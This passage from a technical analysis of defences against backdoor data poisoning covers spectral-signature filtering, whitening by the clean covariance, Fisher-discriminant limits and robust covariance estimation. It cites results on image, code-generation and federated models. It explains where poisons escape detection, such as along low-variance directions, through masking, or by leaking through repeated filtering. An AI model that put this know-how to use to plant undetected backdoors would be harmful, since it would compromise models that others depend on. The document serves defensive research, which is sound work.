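In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) tested plain scoring on a clean-label attack whose training images do not visibly contain the trigger. For each of ten pairs of categories from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they added 100 poisons to 800 clean images of the target category. The filter discarded the 135 highest-scoring images. It found no poisons in eight pairs, and 55 and 8 in the other two. Random removal would have found about 15 each time.

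A poison share of 11% is larger than in any of the CIFAR-10 attacks above, so rarity does not explain the failure. Saha and colleagues suggest that the poisons are not well separated from the clean target images, and support this with a two-dimensional plot. That would resemble case B more than case A. But the plot cannot rule out separation along a lower-variance direction that it doesn't show, and they did not test whitening.

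Their setting also differs because they retrained only the final layer of a network already trained on other images. The representations they scored were therefore fixed before any training on poisoned data, so Tran and colleagues' argument that training amplifies the trigger does not apply. The result shows that plain scoring can fail badly at a high poison share, but it is not evidence that the poisons were hidden in a low-variance direction.

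### Which singular vectors matter in code models?

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* also suggests that a backdoor signal in code may spread over several directions. Le and colleagues partly tested this by poisoning models that summarize Python functions, then comparing filters that used one to three singular vectors with filters that used ten to fifty.

When 1% of the training data was poisoned, the attack success rate after filtering and retraining averaged 97.8% with three vectors or fewer and 10.8% with ten or more. The usual setting of ten vectors reduced it to 0% for all three kinds of trigger tested. At this poison share, then, most of the useful signal lay in the fourth to tenth vectors. The variance formula predicts this for rare poisons, because they add too little variance to rank among the first few vectors.

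The formula also predicts that the signal moves up the list as poisons become more common, so fewer vectors are needed. Le and colleagues conclude that it does, but their data hardly support this. At a poison share of 5%, the average success rate was 76% with few vectors and 82% with many. At 10%, the rates were 90% and 92%. The confidence intervals overlap widely in both cases.

Nearly all the filters did poorly at these higher poisoning rates, perhaps partly because they removed too few examples. Each filter discarded a fixed 10% or 15% of the data, which is at least ten times the number of poisons when 1% of the data is poisoned, but at most one and a half times when 10% is. Without a defence, poisoning 1% of the data was enough for a 100% success rate, so when 10% is poisoned, a filter could remove nine tenths of the poisons and still leave a working backdoor.

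Le and colleagues also tested a newer model, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. With 1% of the data poisoned, moving from ten vectors to fifty halved the attack success rate for two of the three triggers, from 25% to 12.5% and from 100% to 50%. But the share of poison left in the filtered data was almost identical for both settings, about 0.04%, so better detection is unlikely to be the cause. Plain scoring with ten vectors already caught more than 90% of the poisons for every trigger, although too much remained to disable the backdoor reliably.

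### Newer evidence on spectra and detection

How easily a poison can hide depends partly on how the clean variance is distributed. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) measured this for a language model's representations of toxic and safe text. In both sets the singular values fell slowly, with no sharp drop among the first 50, and stayed above a tenth of the top value until roughly the 50th to 75th vector. A tenth of the top singular value means a tenth of the standard deviation, the same ratio as between the quiet and noisy axes in the worked example. If a class of clean examples had a similar spectrum, a shift of several standard deviations along the 60th direction could still add far too little variance to make that direction the top one. However, the texts contained no planted backdoor, so the measurement does not show where a poison would go.

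*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested plain scoring on clean-label attacks against spiking neural networks, which process information as timed pulses. The trigger is a change in the timing of the input. Plain scoring separated the poisons perfectly in two of six settings and did not separate them in the other four.

The paper also ruled out augmentation (random alterations that make training data more varied) as the cause of the two successes. Only the clean examples had been augmented, so the filter might have been detecting that difference. But augmentation alone gave no separation, and the poisons still stood out perfectly when both groups were augmented. The same check would be useful in other experiments, since any difference in how the two groups are prepared can create a shift unrelated to the trigger.

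Some newer defences use plain scoring as only one of several filters. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) is designed for systems where many participants train a shared model on their own data. It combines plain scoring with clustering of each class's activations, because some poisoned examples may not stand out strongly along the leading directions. Clustering does not correct for the clean covariance either, and when Hayase and colleagues tried it on their 500 one-pixel poisons, the attack still succeeded 82% of the time after retraining.

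## What changes when the data are whitened by the clean covariance?

If the defender knows the clean covariance Σ exactly, they can multiply every centred representation by Σ^(−1/2) and score the results as before, by their squared projection onto the top singular vector. This corrects most of the misalignment between that vector and the direction that best separates clean from poisoned representations, but it doesn't reduce their overlap along the best direction. In practice the defender has to estimate Σ from data that may contain poison, but the ideal case shows how much whitening can achieve.

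### Every clean direction has variance 1

The covariance of the whole class, clean and poisoned together, was

C = (1−ε)Σ + εΣ_p + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ.

Whitening multiplies this matrix by Σ^(−1/2) on both sides. The clean part Σ becomes the identity matrix I, which has variance 1 in every direction. The shift Δ becomes w = Σ^(−1/2)Δ, whose length is the Mahalanobis separation ρ. The poisons' own covariance becomes P = Σ^(−1/2)Σ_pΣ^(−1/2). So the whitened class has covariance

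C_w = (1−ε)I + εP + ε(1−ε)wwᵀ.

If the poisons have the same covariance as the clean examples, then P is also the identity and the formula shortens to

C_w = I + ε(1−ε)wwᵀ.

After whitening, the variance is 1 + ε(1−ε)ρ² along the shift and 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. The excess ε(1−ε)ρ² is the signature strength. With ρ = 6, it is 1.71 at a poison share of 5% and 0.36 at 1%. Both are enough to make the shift the direction of greatest variance, because the variance perpendicular to it is only 1.

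Without whitening, v points along the shift only if ‖Δ‖² exceeds (λ − s²)/(ε(1−ε)), where s² is the clean variance along the shift and λ is the largest clean variance along any other axis. Whitening sets both variances to 1, so this threshold becomes zero. In an infinitely large sample, any nonzero shift would make v point along it. In a finite sample, the measured clean variances scatter around 1, and the variance added by the shift has to stand out from that scatter.

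In the bird attack of Tran and colleagues, the reconstruction from their singular values gives the planes a ρ of at least 6.9, but plain scoring would still fail because there are only 125 planes. After whitening by the true clean covariance, the variance along the shift would be at least 2.1, compared with a clean variance of 1 in every direction. This estimate ignores sampling noise, which is large with 5,125 examples in thousands of dimensions, and again assumes a shift of the same length.

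Whitening can only expose a separation that already exists. Hayase and colleagues plotted scores for a three-pixel attack with 125 poisons, using an estimated clean covariance. After whitening, the network's representations of the poisons separate from those of the clean examples, on an axis that runs to about 15 clean standard deviations. The whitened plot for the raw images ends at about 4, roughly where the largest of 5,000 normally distributed scores would fall without any poison.

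### The direction that Fisher's discriminant would choose

Projecting a whitened representation onto the whitened shift gives

wᵀΣ^(−1/2)(h − μ) = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ).

The right-hand side is a projection of the original, unwhitened representation onto the vector Σ⁻¹Δ. Statisticians know this vector as the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard method for telling two labelled groups apart. As *Sparse quadratic classification rules via linear dimension reduction* (2017) describes it, the method looks for the linear combination of measurements that varies most between the groups relative to its variation within them. For a direction u, that means making

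(u·Δ)² / (uᵀΣu)

as large as possible. Substituting u = Σ^(−1/2)q turns the ratio into (q·w)²/(q·q), which is largest when q points along w. The maximum is ρ², and the direction that reaches it is u = Σ^(−1/2)w = Σ⁻¹Δ. So ρ is the gap between the two means, in clean standard deviations, along the direction where that gap is widest.

The direction Σ⁻¹Δ can be far from the line joining the two means. For the slanted shift of (6, 3), the line between the means runs 27 degrees above the noisy axis, while Σ⁻¹Δ is (0.06, 3), about one degree from the quiet axis. The gap along Σ⁻¹Δ is the full ρ of 3.1 standard deviations, against 0.75 along the line between the means, because projecting onto Σ⁻¹Δ loses most of the shift's length but removes nearly all of the noise.

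Fisher's method requires group labels for the examples. The defender doesn't have these labels, but if they know the clean covariance Σ, they can get the same direction from the top singular vector of the whitened data.

Brubaker and Vempala (2008), in *Isotropic PCA and Affine-Invariant Clustering*, drew the same contrast for clustering in general. Their hard case is a pair of "parallel pancakes", two groups that spread widely in every direction except one and are separated along that one. Case A is a two-dimensional version. Earlier spectral methods required the distance between the pancakes to grow with their largest standard deviation, although the pancakes' width does not affect the gap between them. Brubaker and Vempala's algorithm only needs the gap to be large relative to the standard deviation in the separating direction. They also point out that for every mixture an earlier algorithm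 could handle, some linear change of coordinates would make that algorithm fail.

Their guarantee is much less useful for rare poisons, though. Their algorithm isn't given either group's covariance, and the gap required by the guarantee grows with 1/w², where w is a lower bound on the smaller group's share. That factor is 400 at a share of 5% and 10,000 at 1%. The algorithm may work with a much smaller gap than the proof requires, but the size of these factors suggests that knowing the clean covariance helps a lot.

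### The cases after whitening

The next table reworks the two-dimensional example, again with a poison share of 5% and a filter that removes the top 7.5% of the class. Both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance. The last column gives the most poison any method could catch while removing 7.5% of the class.

| Case | Whitened shift | Variance along shift | Poisons removed, no whitening | Poisons removed, whitened | Best possible |
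|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0, 6) | (0, 6) | 2.71 | 7.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| B (6, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 1.02 | about 12% | about 12% | about 19% |
| C (60, 0) | (6, 0) | 2.71 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Slanted (6, 3) | (0.6, 3) | 1.44 | about 12% | about 79% | about 89% |

Case A changes most. Whitening reduces the variance along the noisy axis from 100 to 1 and leaves the variance along the quiet axis at 2.71, so the top singular vector now points along the quiet axis. Along that axis, the poisons lie six clean standard deviations from the clean mean, while the filter's cutoff is only about 2.3 standard deviations from the class mean. The filter misses fewer than one poison in a thousand and removes about 2.6% of the clean examples. The figures are the same for case C because the two cases have the same ρ and, after whitening, differ only in which axis the poisons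 lie along.

In case B the vector already pointed along the shift before whitening, so whitening has nothing to correct. The signature strength is 0.017, and in a real sample, noise could easily hide the difference between 1.017 and 1, so the vector could point in any direction. Whitening could then make detection slightly worse, because it removes the large variance that happened to keep the vector aligned with the shift.

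The gap between 12% and 19% in case B comes from squaring the score. Squaring discards the sign, so the filter removes examples from both ends. A defender who knew which side of the clean examples the poisons were on could remove the whole 7.5% from that end. The cutoff would then be about 1.48 clean standard deviations above the clean mean, and it would remove 6.9% of clean examples and 19% of poisons.

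Whitening raises the share of poisons caught in the slanted case from 12% to 79%. The poisons here are only 6.7 units from the centre in Euclidean distance, while clean examples in the same class are often 10 or 20 units away. Most of the remaining gap to 89% again comes from removing examples from both ends.

### Why no detector can do better than ρ allows

The limits in the last column apply to every detector, linear or nonlinear, that uses only these representations. They follow from how much evidence a single representation can provide for one explanation over the other.

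For two normal distributions with the same covariance, take the probability density of h under the poisoned distribution, divide it by the density under the clean one, and take the logarithm. The quadratic terms cancel, which leaves

ℓ(h) = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m),

where m is the midpoint between the two means. This is Fisher's score with a constant subtracted. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result on statistical tests, shows that the best test flags the examples for which ℓ is highest. No other test catches more poisons while discarding the same share of clean examples.

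The distribution of ℓ is simple. Among clean examples it is normal with mean −ρ²/2 and standard deviation ρ, and among poisons it is normal with mean +ρ²/2 and the same standard deviation. The number of dimensions, the shape of Σ and the direction of the shift matter only through their effect on ρ. If the defender is willing to discard a share a of the clean examples, the largest share of poisons they can catch is

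Φ(ρ − z),

where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability a. Discarding 2.6% of clean examples, for instance, allows the best detector to catch 17% of the poisons at ρ = 1, 52% at ρ = 2, 86% at ρ = 3 and 98% at ρ = 4.

The poison share changes only where the best cutoff lies. *Sequential Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions Using Individual Discriminant Functions* (2022) gives the cutoff that minimises total mistakes as the logarithm of the ratio of the two groups' shares. Here, an example is flagged when ℓ exceeds log((1−ε)/ε), or 2.94 at a poison share of 5%. In case A, this rule misses about 0.6% of the poisons and flags about 0.02% of the clean examples. In case B, the cutoff lies more than five standard deviations above the clean mean, so the rule flags practically nothing. Calling every example clean makes the fewest mistakes there, with an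 error rate of 5%. A defender who minds a missed poison more than a discarded photograph would choose a lower cutoff, but ρ still determines what share of the clean examples they must flag to catch a given share of the poisons.

Cai and Zhang (2018) note in *High-dimensional Linear Discriminant Analysis* that Fisher's rule is a benchmark rather than a practical method, because it requires knowing both means and the covariance.

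The limit remains when nobody has labelled the groups. Chen and Zhang (2021), in *Optimal Clustering in Anisotropic Gaussian Mixture Models*, studied how well any algorithm can recover groups whose spread differs by direction. When all groups share one covariance, they prove that the share of wrongly assigned points can't fall faster than about exp(−ρ²/8), where ρ is the smallest Mahalanobis distance between any two group means. The proof reduces clustering to a separate test for each point between two known normal distributions. After whitening, the best boundary lies ρ/2 from each mean, and exp(−ρ²/8) is how fast a normal tail shrinks at that distance. (It describes the rate for large ρ, not the value. At ρ = 6 it gives 1.1%, while the actual tail is 0.13%.)

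They also give an algorithm that reaches this rate without knowing Σ. It is a variant of Lloyd's algorithm, the usual procedure for k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning each point to the nearest group mean and recomputing the means. Chen and Zhang's version also recomputes the shared covariance in each round and uses it to measure distance. In their simulations, it did much better than ordinary k-means and spectral clustering when the spread was uneven.

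A backdoor defender can't simply rely on this guarantee. It requires every group to hold at least a fixed fraction of an equal share of the points, and it needs a reasonable starting assignment, for which Chen and Zhang suggest ordinary k-means. In case A, ordinary k-means would split the class in half along the noisy axis, regardless of which points are poisoned.

The claim that ρ alone determines how well the two groups can be told apart also depends on their having the same covariance. When the covariances differ, Chen and Zhang need a more complicated measure that involves both. Two groups with the same mean have ρ = 0, but a detector can still tell many of their members apart if one group is much more spread out than the other. A detector that also uses other data, such as another layer's representations or the images themselves, may have information that ρ leaves out.

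### A guarantee for scoring after whitening

SPECTRE was published in 2021 without a proof that its filter would detect poisoned data. Wang and colleagues gave a proof in 2022 and describe it as the first theoretical justification for this kind of defence. They study federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model and the server filters clients by their average representation. But their theorem is about points drawn from a mixture, so it also applies to a single training set.

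The assumptions are as follows.

- The clean representations are independent draws from a normal distribution with covariance Σ, and the poisoned ones from another normal distribution with covariance Σ_p.
- A share ε of all the points is poisoned.
- In whitened coordinates, the poisons' variance is at most ξ in every direction, with ξ below 1. So the poisons vary less than the clean examples in every direction.

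The theorem states that for any chosen power m there are constants c and c′, depending only on m, such that if

ρ ≥ c·√(log(1/ε) + ξ),

then after filtering the poison share is at most c′εᵐ. The result holds with probability at least 9/10, for small enough ε and a large enough sample. With m = 3 and a poison share of 5%, εᵐ is 0.0125%, which is less than one example in a class of 5,250. The constant c′ could make the real bound much weaker.

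Since ξ is below 1 and log(1/ε) is already 3.0 at a poison share of 5%, the condition reduces to ρ being a sufficiently large multiple of √log(1/ε). Poisons with the same covariance as the clean examples have ξ = 1, which is just outside the assumptions, but the steps of the proof also work for them.

The proof covers a simplified version of SPECTRE's filter. The full version uses a score that combines several directions, with a setting that controls how much weight the top direction gets. Wang and colleagues analyse the extreme setting, where the score is the squared projection onto the top singular vector. This is the scoring rule that Tran and colleagues used, applied to whitened data.

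### Alignment, and why ε cancels

With Σ known, the alignment step takes only a few lines. Let g = |v·w| be the distance between the two whitened means along v. Since v is the direction of greatest variance, the variance along it is at least the variance along the shift:

(1−ε) + ε·vᵀPv + ε(1−ε)g² ≥ (1−ε) + ε(1−ε)ρ².

(The right-hand side leaves out the poisons' own variance along the shift, which can only help.) The clean part, 1−ε, is the same on both sides and drops out. Every remaining term has a factor of ε, so we can divide by it. As vᵀPv is at most ξ, the result is

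g² ≥ ρ² − ξ/(1−ε).

For unwhitened data, the same argument gave g² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1−ε)). The clean variance differed between directions, so it didn't cancel, and the poisons' contribution had to outweigh it despite being multiplied by ε. Whitening makes the clean variance equal in every direction, so it cancels. Only the poisons' own spread can then pull v away from the shift, and its contribution shrinks in proportion to the poison share, as the signature does. At ρ = 6 and ξ = 1, the poisons keep a distance of at least 5.9 along v at a poison share of 5%, and almost exactly the same at 1%.

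Wang and colleagues have to allow for an estimated Σ. They start from an ideal matrix, ε(1−ε)wwᵀ, whose leading eigenvector is the direction of the shift. The actual whitened covariance, after subtracting (1−ε)I, differs from this by the poisons' own spread, which is at most εξ, and by the error in the covariance estimate, which is of order ε·log(1/ε). The Davis–Kahan theorem then bounds the angle between the two leading eigenvectors. It limits the sine of the angle to roughly the size of the disturbance divided by the gap between the leading eigenvalue and the others. Here that is a constant times

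ε(log(1/ε) + ξ) / (ε(1−ε)ρ²).

The factor ε cancels again. If ρ² is a large enough multiple of log(1/ε) + ξ, the angle is small and the poisons keep at least half of their separation along v. The logarithm in this step comes from estimating Σ, so it was absent when Σ was known.

### Overlap, and where the power of ε comes from

The filter removes 1.5ε of the class. The clean examples it removes make up between 0.5ε of the class, if it catches every poison, and 1.5ε, if it catches none. They come equally from the two ends of a normal distribution with variance 1, so the cutoff lies between the points that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 0.75ε and 0.25ε. At a poison share ε of 5%, the cutoff is between 1.8 and 2.2 clean standard deviations, and at 1% it is between 2.4 and 2.8. Tran and colleagues used Chebyshev's inequality, which gives cutoffs of 4.5 and 10. The logarithm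 enters at this step because a normal cutoff grows only as √log(1/ε).

Along v, the poisons are normally distributed around a point g away from the clean mean, with standard deviation at most √ξ. If the cutoff is at t, the share of poisons that the filter misses is therefore at most

Q((g − t)/√ξ),

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Suppose g is 5 and t is 2.24, the upper end of the range at a poison share of 5%. If the poisons vary as much as the clean examples, the filter misses about one in 350. If they have half the variance, it misses about one in 20,000. Whitened scoring thus works best on tightly grouped poisons.

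Normal tails shrink like exp(−x²/2). If (g − t)/√ξ is K times √(log(1/ε)/ξ), the missed share is at most about ε raised to the power K²/(2ξ). Moving the poisons further out by a constant factor raises K, and with it the power, so the theorem can offer any m the reader likes at the cost of a larger c. (The published lemma has a stray factor of the number of examples in its bound on the remaining share. The proof shows that this factor belongs to a bound on the count.)

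### How much of the gain comes from whitening?

Lemma 3.1 required the shift to be at least σ√(6/ε), while Wang and colleagues' condition has √log(1/ε) in place of 1/√ε. Besides whitening, the two results differ in their assumptions about tails, since Lemma 3.1 needs only finite variances and the theorem needs normal distributions. To compare the changes on equal terms, the middle rows of the next table apply Tran and colleagues' definition of success to whitened data with a known Σ. Under that definition, less than a fraction ε of either group may lie on the wrong side of the cutoff.

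| Setting | Required at 5% poison | Required at 1% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Unwhitened, finite variance (Lemma 3.1) | 11 times the largest clean standard deviation | 24.5 times |
| Whitened, finite variance | ρ of about 10 | ρ of about 20 |
| Whitened, normal, same covariance | ρ of about 3.8 | ρ of about 5.0 |
| Whitened, normal, estimated Σ (Wang and colleagues) | ρ of 1.7c to 2.0c | ρ of 2.1c to 2.4c |

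Whitening alone changes the units of the numbers but hardly changes their values. In case A, at a poison share of 5%, the required shift is 110 in the first row and 10 in the second. The required shift still doubles when the poison share falls from 5% to 1%, because finite variance does not rule out heavy tails.

Normal tails alone don't remove the dependence on the poison share either. In case A without whitening, both groups were normal, and the required shift still grew from 46 to 100 as the poison share fell from 5% to 1%. Only whitening and light tails together lower the required shift to a level that barely depends on the poison share. A defender whose clean representations have heavy tails should expect to lose part of this gain.

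The theorem gives no usable threshold because Wang and colleagues leave c unspecified, and c grows with the chosen m. Its condition is weaker than that of Lemma 3.1 applied to the whitened data if c is below about 6 at a poison share of 5%, or below about 10 at 1%. Its guarantee is also stronger than the lemma's, since it covers an estimated covariance and lets the remaining poison share fall as any power of ε. The theorem does establish how its requirement changes with the poison share. Lowering the share from 5% to 1% raises the requirement by about a fifth, while the lemma's more than doubles.

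### When a small remainder still matters

Wang and colleagues' experiments show that even a remaining poisoned share of order εᵐ can matter. They trained models on handwritten digits for 12,000 rounds with 3% of clients malicious, filtering in every round. The attack ended with a success rate close to 100% against every existing defence they tried, including SPECTRE. They call this backdoor leakage, in which a little poison gets through in each round and the network learns the trigger over enough rounds.

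They respond by training a second model only on filtered data and stopping it early, before it learns the trigger. A corollary to their theorem supports this for a simple two-layer network on data that form tight, well-separated clusters. If the poison share is at most 1/(4(L−1)), where L is the number of classes, the network stopped early will, with high probability, classify a triggered input correctly. For ten classes the limit is 2.8%.

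When 15% of clients were malicious, applying SPECTRE to representations in every round left attack success rates of 99% on the digits and 76% on CIFAR-10. Adding the early-stopped second model reduced these to 0.7% and 1.4%.

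## Why must the covariance be estimated robustly?

The ordinary covariance matrix C of the whole class is a poor substitute for the unknown clean covariance Σ. The poisons add variance to C along the direction of their shift, so whitening by C removes the variance that would have made them detectable.

Whitening by C changes the covariance of the class to

C^(−1/2) C C^(−1/2) = I.

Whitening any dataset, poisoned or clean, with its own sample covariance gives every direction a variance of exactly 1, so no direction has the greatest variance. Software will still return a top singular vector, but rounding errors determine which one.

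When the poisons have the same covariance as the clean examples, C differs from Σ only by ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ. In clean units, this error along the shift is ε(1−ε)ρ², which equals the signature strength. In case A, whitening by Σ leaves a variance of 2.71 along the quiet axis, while whitening by C reduces it to 1 and shrinks the shift from 6 to 3.6.

### Masking

The poisons also look less distant when the defender measures them against C. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after the addition of a term like ΔΔᵀ, shows by how much. For equal covariances,

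C⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹ − ε(1−ε)Σ⁻¹ΔΔᵀΣ⁻¹ / (1 + ε(1−ε)ρ²).

Multiplying by Δ on both sides gives

ΔᵀC⁻¹Δ = ρ² − ε(1−ε)ρ⁴ / (1 + ε(1−ε)ρ²) = ρ² / (1 + ε(1−ε)ρ²).

The poison mean lies (1−ε)Δ from the overall mean, so its squared distance, measured with C, is

D² = (1−ε)²ρ² / (1 + ε(1−ε)ρ²).

As ρ grows, D² approaches (1−ε)/ε but never exceeds it.

| ρ | ρ² (clean mean, clean covariance) | D² at 5% poison | D² at 1% poison |
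|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| 6 | 36 | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| 12 | 144 | 16.6 | 58.2 |
| 60 | 3,600 | 18.9 | 96.3 |
| no limit | no limit | 19 | 99 |

At a poison share of 5%, moving the poisons ten times further out, from ρ = 6 to ρ = 60, raises D² only from 12 to 19. The ceiling holds even when the groups have different covariances, because C always contains the term ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ, which alone keeps ΔᵀC⁻¹Δ at or below 1/(ε(1−ε)).

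The average squared distance over the whole class, measured with C, is exactly the number of dimensions, d, so whether a squared distance of 12 looks ordinary depends on d. In two dimensions, 12 is still conspicuous. In 50 dimensions, with ρ = 6 and equal covariances, the average squared distance is 61 for poisons and 49 for clean examples, with a standard deviation of about 10 among the clean examples. Measured from the clean mean with the clean covariance, the averages would be 86 and 50.

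*Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (2022) defines masking as a failure to flag outliers because they have distorted the method meant to find them. The opposite error is swamping, where the distortion makes regular observations look like outliers. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017) illustrates masking with two measurements on a set of wines. Ordinary Mahalanobis distances suggest three mild outliers, while distances based on a robust estimate clearly show eight.

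### The classical remedy

That robust estimate is the minimum covariance determinant, which Rousseeuw introduced in the 1980s. The user chooses a number h, at least about half the sample size n, and the method searches for the h observations whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. As *Real-time outlier detection for large datasets by RT-DetMCD* (2019) explains, the determinant corresponds to the volume of an ellipsoid around the data, so these are the most tightly packed observations. Their mean and rescaled covariance serve as the estimates. The method can withstand up to n − h outliers.

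Poisons increase this volume by a simple factor. For equal covariances,

det C = det Σ × (1 + ε(1−ε)ρ²).

In case A the covariance determinant is 100 for the clean examples and 271 for the whole class. The ratio of the two, 2.71, stays the same under a linear change of coordinates, as ρ does, so the method can favour leaving out the poisons even when they lie along a low-variance axis.

Trying every subset is feasible only for tiny samples. Rousseeuw and Van Driessen's 1999 algorithm, FastMCD, instead repeats what *A Stability Framework for Parameter Selection in the Minimum Covariance Determinant Problem* (2024) calls a concentration step. Each step computes the mean and covariance of the current subset, uses them to measure every observation's Mahalanobis distance, and makes the h nearest observations the new subset. The covariance determinant never rises from one step to the next, but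 the final subset may not have the lowest determinant possible.

Robust covariance estimation is harder in high dimensions. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes another of Rousseeuw's estimators, the minimum volume ellipsoid, as provably robust but hard to compute, with approximations that work poorly as the dimension grows. The paper also quotes the statistician Peter Huber, who complained in 1997 that methods with strong guarantees could not handle even a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns. The table of representations for a CIFAR-10 class has more than 5,000 rows and, before any dimensionality reduction, 4,096 columns.

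### A case where sample whitening fails

Wang and colleagues argue in an appendix that their guarantee for scoring after whitening needs a robust estimate. In the example mentioned earlier, with a compact group of poisons along the only quiet direction, the clean mean is zero and the clean covariance is

Σ = σ²(I − (1−δ)uuᵀ),

where u is a unit vector and δ is small. The clean variance is then δσ² along u and σ² in every perpendicular direction. All the poisons sit at the single point au, so ρ² = a²/(δσ²).

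The published condition on δ appears to contain an error. Since the poisons have no spread, the theorem requires ρ to be at least c√log(1/ε), which means

δ ≤ a² / (σ²c² log(1/ε)).

The appendix has a where the bound should have a²/σ². The difference matters because the next step lets σ² grow. If δ stayed fixed, ρ would shrink as σ² grew, and the example would eventually violate the theorem's condition. The argument works with the corrected bound because δ can then shrink in proportion, which keeps the clean variance along u constant while the variance in all other directions grows.

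Suppose case A has 50 dimensions, 49 of them noisy, with a = 6, δσ² = 1 and σ² = 100. The poison share is 5%, and all the poisons are at one point. Without whitening, the class variance is 2.7 along u and 95 in every other direction, so the top singular vector misses the poisons. Whitening by Σ changes these variances to 2.7 and 0.95, so the top singular vector points along u and the filter removes every poison.

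Whitening by C makes all 50 variances equal to 1 and places the poisons 3.5 units from the mean. Wang and colleagues treat the top singular vector as a random direction and bound its inner product with u by 2/d. That bound fits the squared inner product, which averages 1/d. The inner product is typically around 1/√d, or 0.14 here, so the poisons are about half a standard deviation from the mean along the singular vector, well below the filter's cutoff of about 1.8. The filter therefore discards only clean examples, as it does without whitening.

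Scoring by total distance would not help, because the poisons would look more typical than the average clean example. Their squared distance from the mean is 12 regardless of the number of noisy axes, while the clean examples average about 50.

### What equal variances leave behind

Whitening by C removes the differences in variance between directions but leaves other information in the data. Brubaker and Vempala developed "isotropic PCA" for data whose covariance is already the identity.

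The introductory example is a set of points spread evenly over two parallel vertical lines, at x = −1 and x = 1, with y running from −√3 to √3. Both coordinates have variance 1, so ordinary PCA favors neither direction. But if we move every point along its radius onto the unit circle, the average of x² becomes 0.60 and the average of y² becomes 0.40, so the direction that separates the lines now has the larger variance.

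For mixtures of normal distributions, Brubaker and Vempala give less weight to points further from the origin. When one group is much larger, its centre lies close to the origin and the smaller group lies far out, so the weighting favours the larger group and moves the mean towards it along the line joining the two centres. If the groups are equal in size, the mean stays where it is, but the variance shrinks least along that line, so the top singular vector of the weighted data gives the line's direction.

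A class with 5% poison is split unequally between clean and poisoned samples. In case A, after whitening by C, both axes have variance 1, but the quiet axis has a skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) of about 2.1 and the noisy axis has none. Wang and colleagues' counterexample therefore shows that a score based on variance fails after sample whitening, but it doesn't show that the poisons are undetectable.

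Using this information requires more data and stronger assumptions. In 50 dimensions, when the smallest group makes up 5% of the examples, one lemma alone in Brubaker and Vempala's analysis requires more than 100,000 examples, though the method might work with fewer. A defender would also have to rule out that the clean examples are lopsided on their own, for instance because a class contains a small, legitimate subgroup.

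### The filter estimator

SPECTRE's estimator also uses more than the variance. Diakonikolas and colleagues assume a strong attacker, who can inspect the clean sample and replace a share ε of it with arbitrary points. Their general method is to find a one-dimensional test on which the corrupted data look wrong, find a cutoff beyond which too many points lie, discard those points and repeat.

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) gives a procedure for the simplest case, estimating a mean when the clean covariance is known to be the identity. If no direction has a variance far from 1, the sample mean is safe to use. Otherwise, the algorithm projects the data onto the direction with the most abnormal variance, removes the extreme points and checks again. This resembles the spectral signatures method of Tran and colleagues, but it continues until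 the abnormal variance is gone.

When the covariance is unknown, the expected variance in each direction is unknown too. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* addresses this by treating covariance estimation as mean estimation, since the covariance of mean-zero data is the mean of the matrices hhᵀ. The filter then needs the expected variance of hhᵀ, which depends on the data's fourth moments. For a normal distribution, the covariance determines these moments, so the algorithm can compute the fourth moments implied by its current covariance estimate and compare them with those of the data.

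Hayase and colleagues set out the steps as they use them:

1. Split the examples into two halves, pair them off, subtract one member of each pair from the other and divide by √2. The differences have mean zero and the same clean covariance as before.
2. Compute the covariance of the differences and whiten by it. If any points are extremely far out, discard them and repeat this step.
3. Among all quadratic functions of the whitened data, find the one whose variance is largest relative to its variance under a normal distribution.
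4. If that variance is close to the normal value, stop and return the current covariance.
5. Otherwise, discard the points on which the function takes extreme values too often for normal data, and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is ordinary sample whitening, so by step 3 the variance is the same in every direction. The squared projection onto a direction, which is a quadratic function, has variance 2 for whitened normal data. In case A, the squared projections of the differences have variance 2 along the noisy axis but 5 along the quiet one, where a few pairs with one poisoned member lie far out and the rest lie close to zero. Discarding the outlying pairs brings the next covariance estimate closer to Σ.

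Pairing increases contamination. If 5% of the samples are poisoned, almost 10% of the pairs contain at least one poison. The theory also leaves the constants in the cutoffs unspecified. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a naive implementation removed no outliers in many realistic cases, so they tuned the cutoffs on data. After tuning, their errors on synthetic data were barely larger than sampling noise, while those of earlier methods grew with the dimension.

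### Why the error is measured relative to Σ

For clean data from a normal distribution, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the estimate Σ̂ satisfies

‖Σ^(−1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(−1/2) − I‖_F = O(ε log(1/ε))

with probability at least 9/10, given on the order of d²/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors. The subscript F denotes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. It is at least as large as the error in any single direction, so the bound covers every direction at once. According to *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, no method can improve on an error of order ε, so this one is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

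The formula whitens the estimate by the true covariance and compares the result with the identity, so it measures error as a proportion of the clean variance in each direction. A backdoor defender needs this kind of accuracy. Suppose an estimate for case A gives the noisy axis its correct variance of 100 but the quiet axis 10 instead of 1. The absolute error of 9 is small beside 100, but whitening by that estimate shrinks the poisons' shift from 6 to 1.9 and leaves the class with a variance of only 0.27 along the quiet axis, so the top singular vector points along the noisy one. If the estimate instead gives the quiet axis a variance of 0.1, the clean examples alone have a variance of 10 along it after whitening, and the top singular vector points there whether or not the class contains poison.

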